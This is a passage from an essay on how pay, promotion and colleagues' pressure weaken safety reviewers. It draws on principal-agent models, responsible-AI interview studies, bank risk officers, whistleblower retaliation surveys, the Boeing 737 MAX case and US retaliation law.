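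Tools have limits, too. People learn to ignore a test that often fails for no good reason. Tools also check for faults that somebody has already thought of. And a person still has to decide what happens when a director wants to override the result. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. This may be quick, but an agent that got the task wrong when writing the code could easily get it wrong again when checking.

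### The reviewer who wants to be liked

All of these remedies bring reviewers closer to the people they review, which may lead them to stop objecting. Suppose Omar grows tired of eating alone and drops ten of his 20 objections at random. Everybody notices that the cost of delays falls by $5 million, but not that expected losses rise by $20 million. There is about a 60% chance that none of the ten dropped objections was right, in which case his colleagues will say, and he will probably believe, that he has become more practical.

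A reviewer who dropped some of his objections would be unlikely to choose them at random. He would find it easiest to drop those that would annoy the most people, such as an objection to the year's biggest launch. That launch may also put the most patients at risk.

Many of the security chiefs whom Kimberly Ruth and colleagues interviewed described their work in ways that could reflect either good judgment or surrender. They all saw helping the business meet its goals as part of their job, and one said, "My job isn't to make us the most secure". Some limited what they asked for so that executives and colleagues would not think they were "crying wolf". Giving up the requests least likely to prevent harm would have made the company better off and their remaining warnings more credible, but giving up those most likely to cause an argument would have made the company less safe. Interviews can't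 establish which kind of request they gave up, and the chiefs themselves may not know.

Early involvement adds a subtler pressure not to object. If a reviewer helped choose a design in March, objecting to it in November partly means criticizing their own work. They may also have promised the team that the design would pass. A safety champion embedded in the team faces this pressure from close colleagues all year.

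A company could check by having an outsider review a few randomly chosen releases that Omar has approved. If the outsider finds a higher number of serious faults than in earlier years, Omar's popularity is harming the company. If the number stays the same while he raises half as many objections, he has probably learned which ones to leave out.

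## What pay, promotion and internal power reward

Colleagues' opinions affect how pleasant work is for Ruth and Omar, but raises and promotions depend on a yearly review of what each person achieved. Ruth's teammates can list the features they released, while she can list a two-week delay and an accident she may have prevented.

A director can't learn much about an engineer from the absence of an accident. Suppose a product has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year if a careful engineer built it and a 3% chance if a careless one did. A director who starts out thinking that a new engineer is equally likely to be either should be only 50.5% confident that the engineer is careful after a year without an accident, and 55% confident after ten such years. By contrast, she learns about a late release on the day it is late. A company that pays for results will therefore give hardly any credit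 for prevention, even if its directors care about safety and reason correctly.

### A bonus for the part of the job that someone can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what an employer should do when it can measure only part of a job. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing. For Ruth, a simple version of the model is:

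pay = w + b × (measured shipping)

Here w is her fixed salary and b is her bonus for each unit of shipping. She divides her time between shipping and safety, and nobody can measure the safety work. The two economists assumed that people don't mind working up to some limit, so an employee on a flat salary will still work and divide her hours however the employer asks.

Suppose Ruth is content to work 40 hours a week, and her manager asks her to spend 30 on shipping and 10 on testing. Each hour of shipping is worth $100 to the company. The 10 hours of testing prevent faults that would cost $3,000 a week on average. On a flat salary, she splits her time as asked, so the company gets $3,000 a week from her shipping and loses nothing to those faults.

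The company then offers her $20 for every hour's worth of shipping. Testing earns her nothing extra, so she moves all ten testing hours to shipping and works six more hours because they now pay. Her manager's chart shows only that her measured output has risen by 53%, to $4,600. After losing $3,000 to faults and paying her a $920 bonus, the company is left with $680.

A smaller bonus wouldn't solve the problem. If Ruth cares only about money and how tired she gets, even $1 an hour would move all ten hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when a job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus is zero, even for an employee who doesn't mind an uncertain income. More generally, the best bonus gets smaller as the tasks compete more for the employee's time, and larger if doing one task makes the other easier, as when an automatic test rig helps Ruth both write code faster and find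 faults.

An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for tasks that compete with it. When nobody can measure the task, only the second option is left. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this could explain why so many employers pay flat wages. Independent owners of McDonald's and Burger King restaurants kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A manager on commission might have let the restaurant run down at the company's expense. The pattern fits their model, though it doesn't rule out other explanations.

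A company without bonuses can still have a large b, because promotions have the same effect. If a promotion is worth $30,000 to Ruth and each late release makes it ten percentage points less likely, each late release costs her an expected $3,000.

### How far pride goes

Most engineers would not abandon testing for an extra dollar an hour. Suppose the first hour of testing each week is worth $20 in professional pride to Ruth, an engineer, and each further hour is worth $2 less than the last. She will keep testing as long as the next hour is worth more to her than the bonus she would earn by shipping instead.

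| Bonus per hour of shipping | Hours of testing |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| $5 | 8 |
| $11 | 5 |
| $21 | 0 |

Engineers' pride in their work protects safety work much better against weak incentives to ship than against strong ones. A company that hires people who care about patients can offer somewhat larger bonuses for shipping without losing that safety work, but those people may not stay in charge. An engineer who tests for five hours ships less than a colleague who lacks that pride and doesn't test at all. If the company promotes people for shipping, after ten years most of its directors will be people who found it easy to skip the tests.

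A sense of mission can also lead engineers to favor shipping. An engineer who believes the new pump will save lives may take pride in getting it to hospitals early, and may see Ruth's ten hours as a delay that harms patients. Whether a sense of mission offsets the bonus depends on which task people think the mission requires.

### Promoting the firefighters

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from an engineer at a car company. The two researchers had spent a decade studying why companies fail to improve how they work, with more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries such as cars, semiconductors and oil.

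Repenning and Sterman describe a "capability trap" that begins when a team falls behind its target. The team can either work more or improve its process, for example by maintaining machines or finding the causes of defects. Improvement takes months to show results for a simple machine and can take years in product development. Once people can't work any more hours, they spend less time on improvement. Output rises at once, because a machine that misses its maintenance keeps running for a while. When it breaks down, the team falls further behind and cuts improvement again.

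Managers can easily learn the wrong lesson from it. In one of the article's examples, a manager puts pressure on workers, and each of them works six more productive hours a week. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and less web surfing, and four from dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees the six hours, overestimates the benefit of pressure by a factor of three, and concludes that the workers had been lazy. Ruth's 400 restarts would be an obvious thing for her team to drop, and the team would look better without them for several months.

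As crises become more common, the company promotes people who rescue projects. "Frankly, that's how I got where I've gotten," one project leader told the researchers. These "war heroes" become senior managers and favor people like themselves. An engineer who catches a fault in March has no rescue to describe, even though the same engineer could have won praise by missing it then and fixing it in November.

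The same companies taught engineers to hide problems. One development group's motto was never to reveal a problem without also having the solution. Engineers elsewhere called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each of them concealed known defects, hoping someone else's would come out first and give everybody more time. Detert and Edmondson found a similar belief that people need a solution before speaking up, which people seemed to carry from job to job. The engineers at these companies had a current reason to believe it, because they feared what their managers would do.

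Repenning and Sterman observed these dynamics in almost every organization they studied, but the organizations were not a random sample, and the simulations in the article illustrate the theory without testing it. Firefighters also deserve some of the credit they get, because when pumps are failing in hospitals, somebody has to fix them that night. A company should reward that work, but afterwards it should ask what caused the failure and whether the people who fixed it were among those who had skipped the maintenance.

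### What AI product teams report

Most research on rewards in AI work is about "responsible AI", a broad term for efforts to make AI systems fair, private, safe and accountable. People who do this work often worry about biased decisions rather than physical injury, but they face product deadlines much as Omar does.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019. Eleven did their responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations, and most interviewees said their companies judged them on work that brought in revenue. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in a model about to go into use. Some of these volunteers had risked their careers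 to do so. A few organizations had begun to make the work an explicit, paid part of people's roles.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because the workers had no authority or budget and had to win over colleagues one at a time. One worker avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Colleagues were mostly friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money, and launch dates usually came first. One director outside the ethics teams worked at a company that academics had repeatedly criticized for racial bias in its algorithms. He said that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up at the company.

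Demands for measurement caused problems. An intern at a company that made its money from users' attention had to look for proof that slowing the product down would cost less than the harm it prevented, but he never saw anyone produce it. Engineers who received a tool for checking fairness wanted to know whether the passing score was 80% or 85%, and often there was no good answer. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the personal relationships that the work depended on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

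Since nobody had made objecting part of the process, whoever objected took the risk personally. One interviewee said it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it". Another, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day without protection. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. People with the worst experiences may be underrepresented because they were less free to talk, or overrepresented because they were more eager to.

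For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States who used generative AI in their work or built it into products, and surveyed 303 people in related roles in several countries. One interviewee complained that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", and that someone who couldn't ship a product couldn't get promoted. Another assumed that other teams had already checked whether a tool was responsible to use.

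In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using AI responsibly, and 77% said it was unclear what "responsibility" looks like. The two problems are connected, because a manager can hardly reward someone for work that nobody can describe. In that respect, the product managers were in the situation Holmstrom and Milgrom analyzed.

About 80% of respondents had adopted at least one responsible practice, but only 14% had done adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Clear incentives were associated with more expensive practices such as audits. They had no statistically significant link with protecting private data or documenting models, which one person can do without delaying a release. Written policies and commitment from leaders were associated with every practice. The largest association was for adversarial testing, where the odds were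 about 14 times as high among people with a policy on generative AI. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, that would mean a little over 40% of people with one did.

These are associations in one survey, and companies that already test their systems may be more likely to write policies about it. Only about half of the respondents called themselves product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. Many were in industries such as manufacturing and retail, so the results apply more to companies that use AI than to those that develop it. Google funded the research, and a large technology company circulated the interview invitation, though Smith and colleagues promised participants that the company would not see their data.

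The ethics workers had thought product managers made the decisions. The product managers thought executives above them did, and that their own job was to follow standards others had set. If the product managers are right, an ethics worker can spend months persuading one who shares the concern but lacks the power to delay the launch and would lose a promotion by trying.

### Risk officers in banks

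Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives one reason to employ someone like Omar. They found that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and attach stronger incentives to the first job. But a salaried reviewer can be free to care about safety and still have no influence. Banks are a good place to study the effect of influence, because many have a chief risk officer and their losses eventually become public.

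Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. They scored the strength of each company's risk function from six facts:

- whether it had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
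- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

Principal component analysis, a statistical method, combined the six facts into one index, giving more weight to those that tended to vary together. Only one of the six is whether the title exists, while three concern the risk officer's rank and pay. This matters because companies adopted the title much faster than they gave risk officers high rank and pay. The share of companies with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, but in 2009 the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5%.

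Ellul and Yerramilli measured the danger of large losses by the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of days each year, which averaged 4.7%. Companies with stronger risk functions in 2005 and 2006 had smaller falls during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, an increase of one standard deviation in the index of risk-function strength went with a reduction of between 5% and 13% in this measure, depending on the method. A 13% reduction would turn a 4.7% fall into one of about 4.1%.

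A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more status. In that case, raising the risk officer's status at another bank would do little to reduce risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. Banks whose share prices fell most during Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did, so their habits seem to have persisted despite the losses.

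Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any part of its culture that stays the same, and still found the link with lower risk. But a bank's leaders may become more cautious after a scare, then cut risks and promote the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes in caution could not entirely explain the results, though they wrote that separating the two explanations is very difficult.

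After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared companies just above and just below these thresholds, and also examined how risk changed in companies that had to comply. Neither the committee nor the officer had a detectable causal effect on risk near the thresholds, although risk fell after the law passed. One possible explanation is that the law could not make anyone at a bank listen to the risk officer it had to appoint. The result also provides little evidence about the very largest banks, which are far above both thresholds.

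Power over particular decisions looks more effective. In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) studied 75,000 mortgage applications at a bank that required risk managers to approve any loan that scored above a risk threshold. Applications just above and just below the threshold were nearly alike except for the extra approval, and the bank also moved the threshold during the study. The risk managers' involvement cut defaults by more than half. This is much better evidence of cause than comparing cautious banks with reckless ones, though it comes from a single lender.

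The bank deliberately gave loan officers and risk managers opposing incentives, the former to lend more and the latter to limit risk, as Berg (2014) explains in a working-paper version. In slides for a talk that year, Berg compared the risk manager to the devil's advocate, who argued against proposed saints. The advocate knew no more than anyone else and the church rarely rejected a candidate, but his presence was enough to make people behave. DeYoung (2014), in *Session on "Risk Management"*, considered the results large and robust but wanted to know more about what happened inside the bank.

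If the devil's-advocate explanation is right, a count of Omar's rejections is a poor measure of his worth. Programmers may fix the restart code in June because they know he will look at it in November. He would then reject nothing, and a director trying to save money might conclude the company didn't need him. A bank can count defaults within a few years, but the pump company might wait decades for enough accidents to tell whether Omar makes a difference.

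### Changing the rewards without inviting new tricks

The most direct remedy in the model is to reduce the reward for shipping. The company would probably ship somewhat less, and managers could quietly restore the old incentive by promoting whoever shipped the most. Most proposals therefore try to reward safety work as well.

**Separate promotion criteria.** The company could judge Omar by the quality of his decisions. Each year, experienced reviewers from another division might read ten of them, including both approvals and objections, and assess whether each was reasonable given what he knew at the time. He could then earn credit without waiting for an accident. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed similarly wanted performance evaluations to recognize qualitative work. The panel should draw the ten decisions at random, because Omar would choose the ones that make the best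 stories. He may still prefer objections that are easy to explain to ones that matter more. The separate career ladder might also stop below the level at which people decide about releases, which would leave the war heroes in charge.

An independent reporting line could let someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the release set Omar's pay. That would remove his manager's most obvious means of pressure, but program directors could still bring him in late, withhold test results or move his best people to another project. The independent boss also needs a budget and a salary, and if the chief executive sets both, the chief executive can put the same pressure on that boss. Bosses outside the product teams may also judge Omar by how many problems he raises, because they can't easily see the rest of his work, and that would give him a reason to object to harmless things.

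**Shared targets.** A company could tie the whole product team's bonus to a safety target for the pump, so that Ruth's colleagues want her tests to succeed as much as she does. But if the target is "no serious faults reported before release", Ruth's three bad restarts would cost everyone on the team money and give them good reason to wish she had kept quiet. A target of passing a fixed test avoids this but tempts people to repeat the test. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, found this behavior among loan officers who earned more by lending more and whose bank approved loans by a computed score. The officers increasingly scored an application several times to get it over the cut-off.

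The same trick would work on the pump. If it fails after three of every 400 restarts on average, a run of 400 restarts has only about a 5% chance of no failures. A team allowed ten tries has about a 40% chance of at least one clean run, and with 14 tries the chance is slightly better than even. The company could prevent this by having the test rig record every run and counting them all.

**Paying for verified findings.** Rewarding each confirmed fault lets the company measure some safety work, but people will then look for whatever pays best. Suppose Ruth can spend a day finding four trivial faults at $200 each, or searching for a dangerous one, with a 2% chance of finding it and earning $20,000. She would make $800 from the trivial faults and an average of $400 from the search. The company would have to offer more than $40,000 for the dangerous fault to make searching for it pay better on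 average, and a reward that large might lead a programmer to plant a fault and tell a friend where to look.

Verification also takes time. Ruth has three failures and no known cause, so she might keep her finding to herself until she could prove it and claim the reward. By then the pump could be in use. The company could instead pay a smaller sum at once for any report that an independent reviewer thinks worth investigating, whether or not it turns out to be right. This would bring in more weak reports, and the company would have to pay someone to read them.

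## How often objectors face retaliation, and what form it takes

If a company bases raises on how much engineers ship, an engineer who spends time on a safety concern can miss out on a raise without anyone wanting to punish her. It is retaliation only if the company denied her the raise because she spoke up. Her pay slip looks the same either way, so researchers who count retaliation mostly depend on what employees believe about other people's motives.

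### From silence at lunch to dismissal

Retaliation against Ruth could take any of these forms, roughly from mild to severe:

- colleagues stop talking to her or leave her off messages;
- her manager no longer asks what she thinks or invites her to design meetings;
- she gets the dullest assignments;
- she gets a poor review and misses a raise or promotion;
- the company transfers her, demotes her or takes away her duties;
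- the company fires her or pushes her to resign;
- someone threatens her or warns other employers not to hire her.

Mild forms of retaliation seem to be the most common. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American nonprofit, has surveyed employees about misconduct at work since 1994. In ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), the five most common forms at American companies were being ignored by coworkers, being ignored by a supervisor, exclusion from decisions or activities, unwelcome assignments and verbal abuse from coworkers. Each had a rate between 21% and 25%.

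Famous cases involve harsher treatment. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries. Between 27% and 37% were harassed, between 20% and 30% were unjustly fired, and at least four received death threats. The lower figure in each range counts only the clear cases, and the upper one also includes every unclear case. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of roughly half and helped those of at least 17%.

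Mild retaliation is the hardest to prove because each instance can be explained innocently. Suppose Ruth's manager invited her to eight of the ten design meetings before her objection and four of the ten after it. If the objection made no difference, a drop at least that large would still happen by chance about 8% of the time. Her manager could also say that the later meetings were about the screen, which she doesn't work on.

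The law may not cover such slights. Since 1978, American federal law has barred managers from using a "personnel action", an official decision about someone's job, to punish a federal employee for disclosing wrongdoing. A coworker who eats at another table hasn't taken a personnel action. But if exclusion makes Ruth's work worse, as the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed feared it would, her manager can truthfully criticize her work in her review.

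### How a report turns into a dispute

In many accounts of whistleblowing, someone reports a problem internally, gets no adequate answer, reports it more widely, and then faces retaliation. Suppose Ruth's manager ships the pump despite the three bad restarts. Ruth writes to the vice president for quality, who thanks her and does nothing. In March she writes to the medical device regulator, and in April the company moves her to testing packaging.

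The 30 cases partly fit this pattern. Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organization, and the other half went outside from the start. At least 83% made their last report to an outsider. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem.

According to ECI's *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report*, most retaliation happens within three weeks of a report, though it can continue for a year or longer. Few disputes get from a manager to a regulator in three weeks, so many employers or coworkers are probably reacting to an internal report.

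Past ECI research also found that the more places an employee reports a problem, the more likely they are to face retaliation. ECI concludes that companies should act quickly so that nobody needs to report twice. The advice is sound, but retaliation may also cause the extra reports. If Ruth's manager had moved her to packaging in January, she would have had a new reason to write to the regulator in March, and that letter could not have caused the move.

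Many reports lead to no retaliation. The Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that hears federal employees' appeals, ran a survey in 1980 and described it in *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984). Of the employees whom others had identified as the source of a report, 55% said nothing happened to them as a result, and about 11% said they got credit for it.

### What the rates count

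MSPB asked federal employees about retaliation again in 1992 and 2010. About 42,000 people answered the 2010 survey, according to MSPB's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), which compares the two. ECI's latest global survey questioned 75,495 employees in 42 countries through online panels in late 2022 and early 2023. The Institute of Business Ethics surveyed 12,000 employees in 16 countries, according to Dental Nursing's *Bullying and harassment go unreported in the workplace*.

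| Source | People counted | Share who faced retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| MSPB, 1992 and 2010 | Federal employees who reported wrongdoing and thought others had identified them | About a third, including threats |
| ECI, 42 countries | Employees who reported misconduct they had seen | 46% (median country) |
| ECI, United States | The same, at for-profit companies only | 49% |
| Institute of Business Ethics, 2024 | Employees who raised concerns about misconduct | 46% |
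| Beri and Baker | 30 well-known whistleblowers | 57% to 67% |

Both international surveys found an average retaliation rate of 46%, but in both, rates varied widely between countries. ECI's ranged from 30% in Brazil to 74% in India. The Institute of Business Ethics found a rate of 29% among its British respondents, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported*.

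The same survey responses can produce a retaliation rate about half as high when it is calculated among all employees rather than only those who reported misconduct. In ECI's median country, 65% of employees saw misconduct in the past year, 72% of those reported it, and 46% of those who reported it perceived retaliation. Multiplying these medians gives about 22% of all employees. EY's *Global Integrity Report* gives a figure of 16% of employees, but that includes people who only saw someone else suffer for reporting. It shouldn't be compared with the 46% as evidence that retaliation is rarer, because the 46% covers only people who reported misconduct.

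The surveys also cover different kinds of wrongdoing. MSPB asked whether people had observed or had direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, and 11% said they had. ECI asked about 26 kinds of misconduct, so its respondents had presumably reported many smaller matters and had more chances to connect a bad week at work with something they had reported.

ECI's American figures have varied too much to show a reliable trend. The rate rose from 15% to 22% in two years, according to IR Impact's *Where next for business ethics?* (2012), and ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) put it at 44%. For 2020, ECI's two later reports give 71% and 66%, the latter covering only for-profit companies, while EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics' *Workplace Retaliation* (2022) quotes an earlier ECI figure of 79%. Retaliation probably did not become four or five times as common in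 a decade and then partly decline. ECI has used several outside firms to collect its data and has changed its methods over the years. MSPB's rate, by contrast, hardly changed in 18 years.

All of these surveys record what people perceived, and some people who reported a problem would have felt mistreated anyway. If 20% of similar employees who reported nothing felt just as mistreated, reporting would account for only 26 of ECI's 46 percentage points. But ECI also missed some retaliation because it surveyed only people working at least 20 hours a week. Like DORA, it left out anyone who had lost a job for speaking up and not found another.

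Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, management researchers who have worked extensively with MSPB's data, asked in *Whistle-Blowing* (1996) whether it was a myth that most whistleblowers suffer retaliation. The surveys suggest that most federal whistleblowers do not. But a one-in-three chance of threats or reprisal would still deter many people. If Ruth had put her risk at 33% rather than 20%, her expected loss from a missed raise would have risen from 10 days' pay to more than 16.

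None of these rates closely matches Ruth's situation. In 2010, only 4.6% of the federal employees who had seen wrongdoing named a danger to public health or safety as the most serious example. People might be more forgiving of Ruth than of someone who reports fraud, because she is reporting a fault in a pump rather than accusing a person. But she also wants to stop a release, which might make them less forgiving. The rates also come from people who had decided to report, and some of those who stayed silent may have done so because their managers were more likely to retaliate.

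### Where retaliation is more likely

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. The correlations show which circumstances go along with retaliation but not how common it is, so the table of rates leaves them out. They concluded that context might predict retaliation better than the whistleblower's personal traits or the nature of the wrongdoing. They also found that all of these factors were more closely related to whether people intended to report than to whether they did, which fits the gap between questionnaire answers and behavior in the plank experiments.

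Perceived retaliation varies with where people work. In ECI's American survey, 74% of people who worked mainly at clients' or changing sites perceived retaliation after reporting, compared with 46% of people at their employer's own sites and 42% of remote workers. ECI attributes the difference to people on the road reporting more, but that can't fully explain it, because each rate counts only people who reported something. People on the road may also report to more places, or have supervisors who barely know them.

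Punishing confirmed violations may reduce retaliation. People who reported misconduct in organizations that did so were 34% less likely to perceive retaliation. This is a correlation, but coworkers would plausibly hesitate to retaliate against someone whose report the company had visibly acted on.

### Why famous cases look worse

Beri and Baker chose their 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. Such lists can overstate how often retaliation happens, because a firing makes news and a lawsuit produces documents. Suppose 1,000 people report a serious problem and 300 of them suffer retaliation. If 4% of those 300 become famous but only 1% of the other 700 do, the list will contain 12 people who suffered retaliation and seven who did not. The rate on the list will be 63%, although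 the true rate is 30%.

Only four of the 30 had sought anonymity, and Beri and Baker think that famous cases underrepresent people who did. Anonymous people are harder to punish, so leaving them out also raises the retaliation rate. The lists include only people whose reports succeeded in exposing something. They would omit an engineer whom the company fired quietly and no journalist believed, which lowers the rate.

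Thirty cases would be a small sample even without these problems. If 17 people in a random sample of 30 whistleblowers had suffered retaliation, the rate among all whistleblowers could plausibly be from 39% to 73%. Public sources also tend to record dismissals rather than withheld invitations, so the 57% to 67% is mostly a rate of fairly serious retaliation. The 46% in the surveys includes people whom colleagues ignored. The case studies are better evidence of how bad retaliation can get and how disputes develop than of the risk to an ordinary engineer.

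### Boeing

In 2018, before the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, a factory supervisor named Ed Pierson told his superiors that he was worried about corner-cutting. "I'm hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing aircraft," he wrote, according to a 2020 congressional report quoted in The Irish Times. The newspaper reported that his superiors ignored him. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

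Pierson warned about how the factory built the planes, but investigators traced the crashes mainly to flight-control software that pushed the nose down when a sensor gave a false reading. His case is therefore good evidence of how Boeing handled a warning, but it does little to show that acting on it would have prevented the crashes.

John Barnett, one of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, was a quality manager at the South Carolina factory where Boeing builds the 787. He said managers had punished him for reporting defects, and he filed a retaliation claim in 2017. Boeing denied retaliating against him. Barnett died in March 2024, during the week he was giving testimony and before a judge had ruled on his claim.

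After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing set up a reporting program called Speak Up in 2019 and a campaign called "Seek, Speak, & Listen" in 2020. It also changed how it manages the employees who do safety work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. The FAA delegates much of its work checking designs and planes to more than 1,000 Boeing employees known as unit members, who act for the government while Boeing pays them. In 2021 Boeing separated the management of these employees from the design engineers, and in 2022 it gave them an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser to whom they could take concerns.

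Congress had ordered an outside review of all this. The panel's members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, conducted over 250 interviews at six sites and drew on seven surveys. FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report*, which came out in February 2024, contains 27 findings. Several concern retaliation:

- Managers who decided pay, promotions and discipline might also investigate safety reports from their own part of the company, which made some employees hesitate to report.
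- Employees doubted that Speak Up would keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. But the panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded and resolved the concerns that managers received.
- People who made reports did not consistently learn what came of them.
- The reorganization had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against unit members but had not removed them, particularly in salary decisions and in the rankings that determined who went on furlough. Some unit members described changes in how their leaders behaved and new assignments they had not asked for.
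- An engineer's company supervisor, who controlled pay and career prospects, also took part in the yearly audit of the engineer's work for the FAA.

The panel also noticed that Boeing paid attention to "Speak" but little or none to "Seek" or "Listen". Product safety accounted for only about 4% of the 2022 annual bonus under the executive pay plan. The panel asked for figures on whether the measures to protect unit members were working, but Boeing supplied none.

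This is strong evidence of fear and of opportunities for retaliation, but the panel used mainly qualitative methods and did not estimate how often retaliation happened. It recommended that Boeing hire outside professionals to assess its safety culture regularly.

Boeing said it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up, "but there is more work to do", according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. It promised to review the panel's assessment carefully. The panel had given Boeing six months to produce an action plan with dates. The FAA said it would make sure the company dealt with the recommendations comprehensively, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*.

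Two months later, the engineers' union accused Boeing of retaliating against two unit members who had insisted in 2022 that it redo some safety analysis. The union said both had then received poor performance reviews. Boeing said it had investigated and found no evidence of retaliation.

In June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It had investigated a January 2024 accident in which a door plug blew off a 737 MAX in flight because the plane had left the factory without four bolts. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, although the unit member had found that the plane did not meet the standards.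 The allegation concerns pressure before a decision rather than punishment after one, but the panel had warned about this kind of pressure.

The criminal case against Boeing over the 737 MAX crashes was about deceiving the FAA, so it did not decide whether the company punishes people who raise safety objections. In May 2024, the Justice Department said Boeing had broken a 2021 agreement in the case by failing to run an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disputed this. A judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the department's request.

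### Proving retaliation

Suppose the pump company fires Ruth two weeks after she objects. Her lawyer would usually point to the timing first, but timing alone doesn't prove retaliation. If the company fires 4% of its engineers a year, any one of them has about a 0.2% chance of being fired in a given three weeks. That makes coincidence seem unlikely in Ruth's case, but at that rate, about 23 of every 10,000 engineers who object would be fired within three weeks by coincidence. A long gap doesn't rule out retaliation either, because a manager who wants revenge may have to wait for the yearly review.

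Ruth's case would be more convincing if she could compare herself with other engineers. If three of them had also delayed a release that year, for reasons unrelated to safety, and had all gotten raises, her delay would be a poor explanation for her losing her job. The company would reply that no two delays are alike. That is true, and with only four people it is hard to test whether the differences explain the outcomes.

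The employer's stated reason matters too. A court would want to know whether anyone recorded the complaint about Ruth's work before she objected, whether the company held other people to the same rule, and whether its explanation stayed the same. If her manager blames her slow testing in May and a budget cut in September, her case becomes easier to make.

American laws differ on how much an employee must prove in a retaliation case. Under several federal laws, including those that protect people who report securities fraud or aviation safety violations, the employee has to show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the employer's decision, meaning that it played some part. The employer can still win, but only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway, which is a higher standard than "more likely than not."

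The Supreme Court explained the test in 2024 in *Murray v. UBS Securities*. Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. The bank fired him soon afterward, despite a strong performance review, and said it was cutting costs. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the jury was not required to find that UBS intended to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that Murray had to prove that his complaint contributed to the firing, but not that anyone at UBS felt hostile toward him.

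This matters for people like Ruth because a manager can remove an objector without malice, for instance if he sincerely thinks the team will run more smoothly without her. Murray's case continued after the ruling, and in 2025 the appeals court ordered a new trial because it thought the judge had given the jury too loose a test, which was that a report counted if it "tended to affect" the decision.

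An employee's claim can also fail before anyone considers motives. MSPB warns that a federal whistleblower who misses even one of the legal conditions may get no redress from it. In 2001, for example, a court held that employees who told a wrongdoer about his own misconduct had not disclosed anything, since he already knew. Under that rule, which Congress changed in 2012, a federal engineer in Ruth's place might have lost her protection by talking first to the person responsible.

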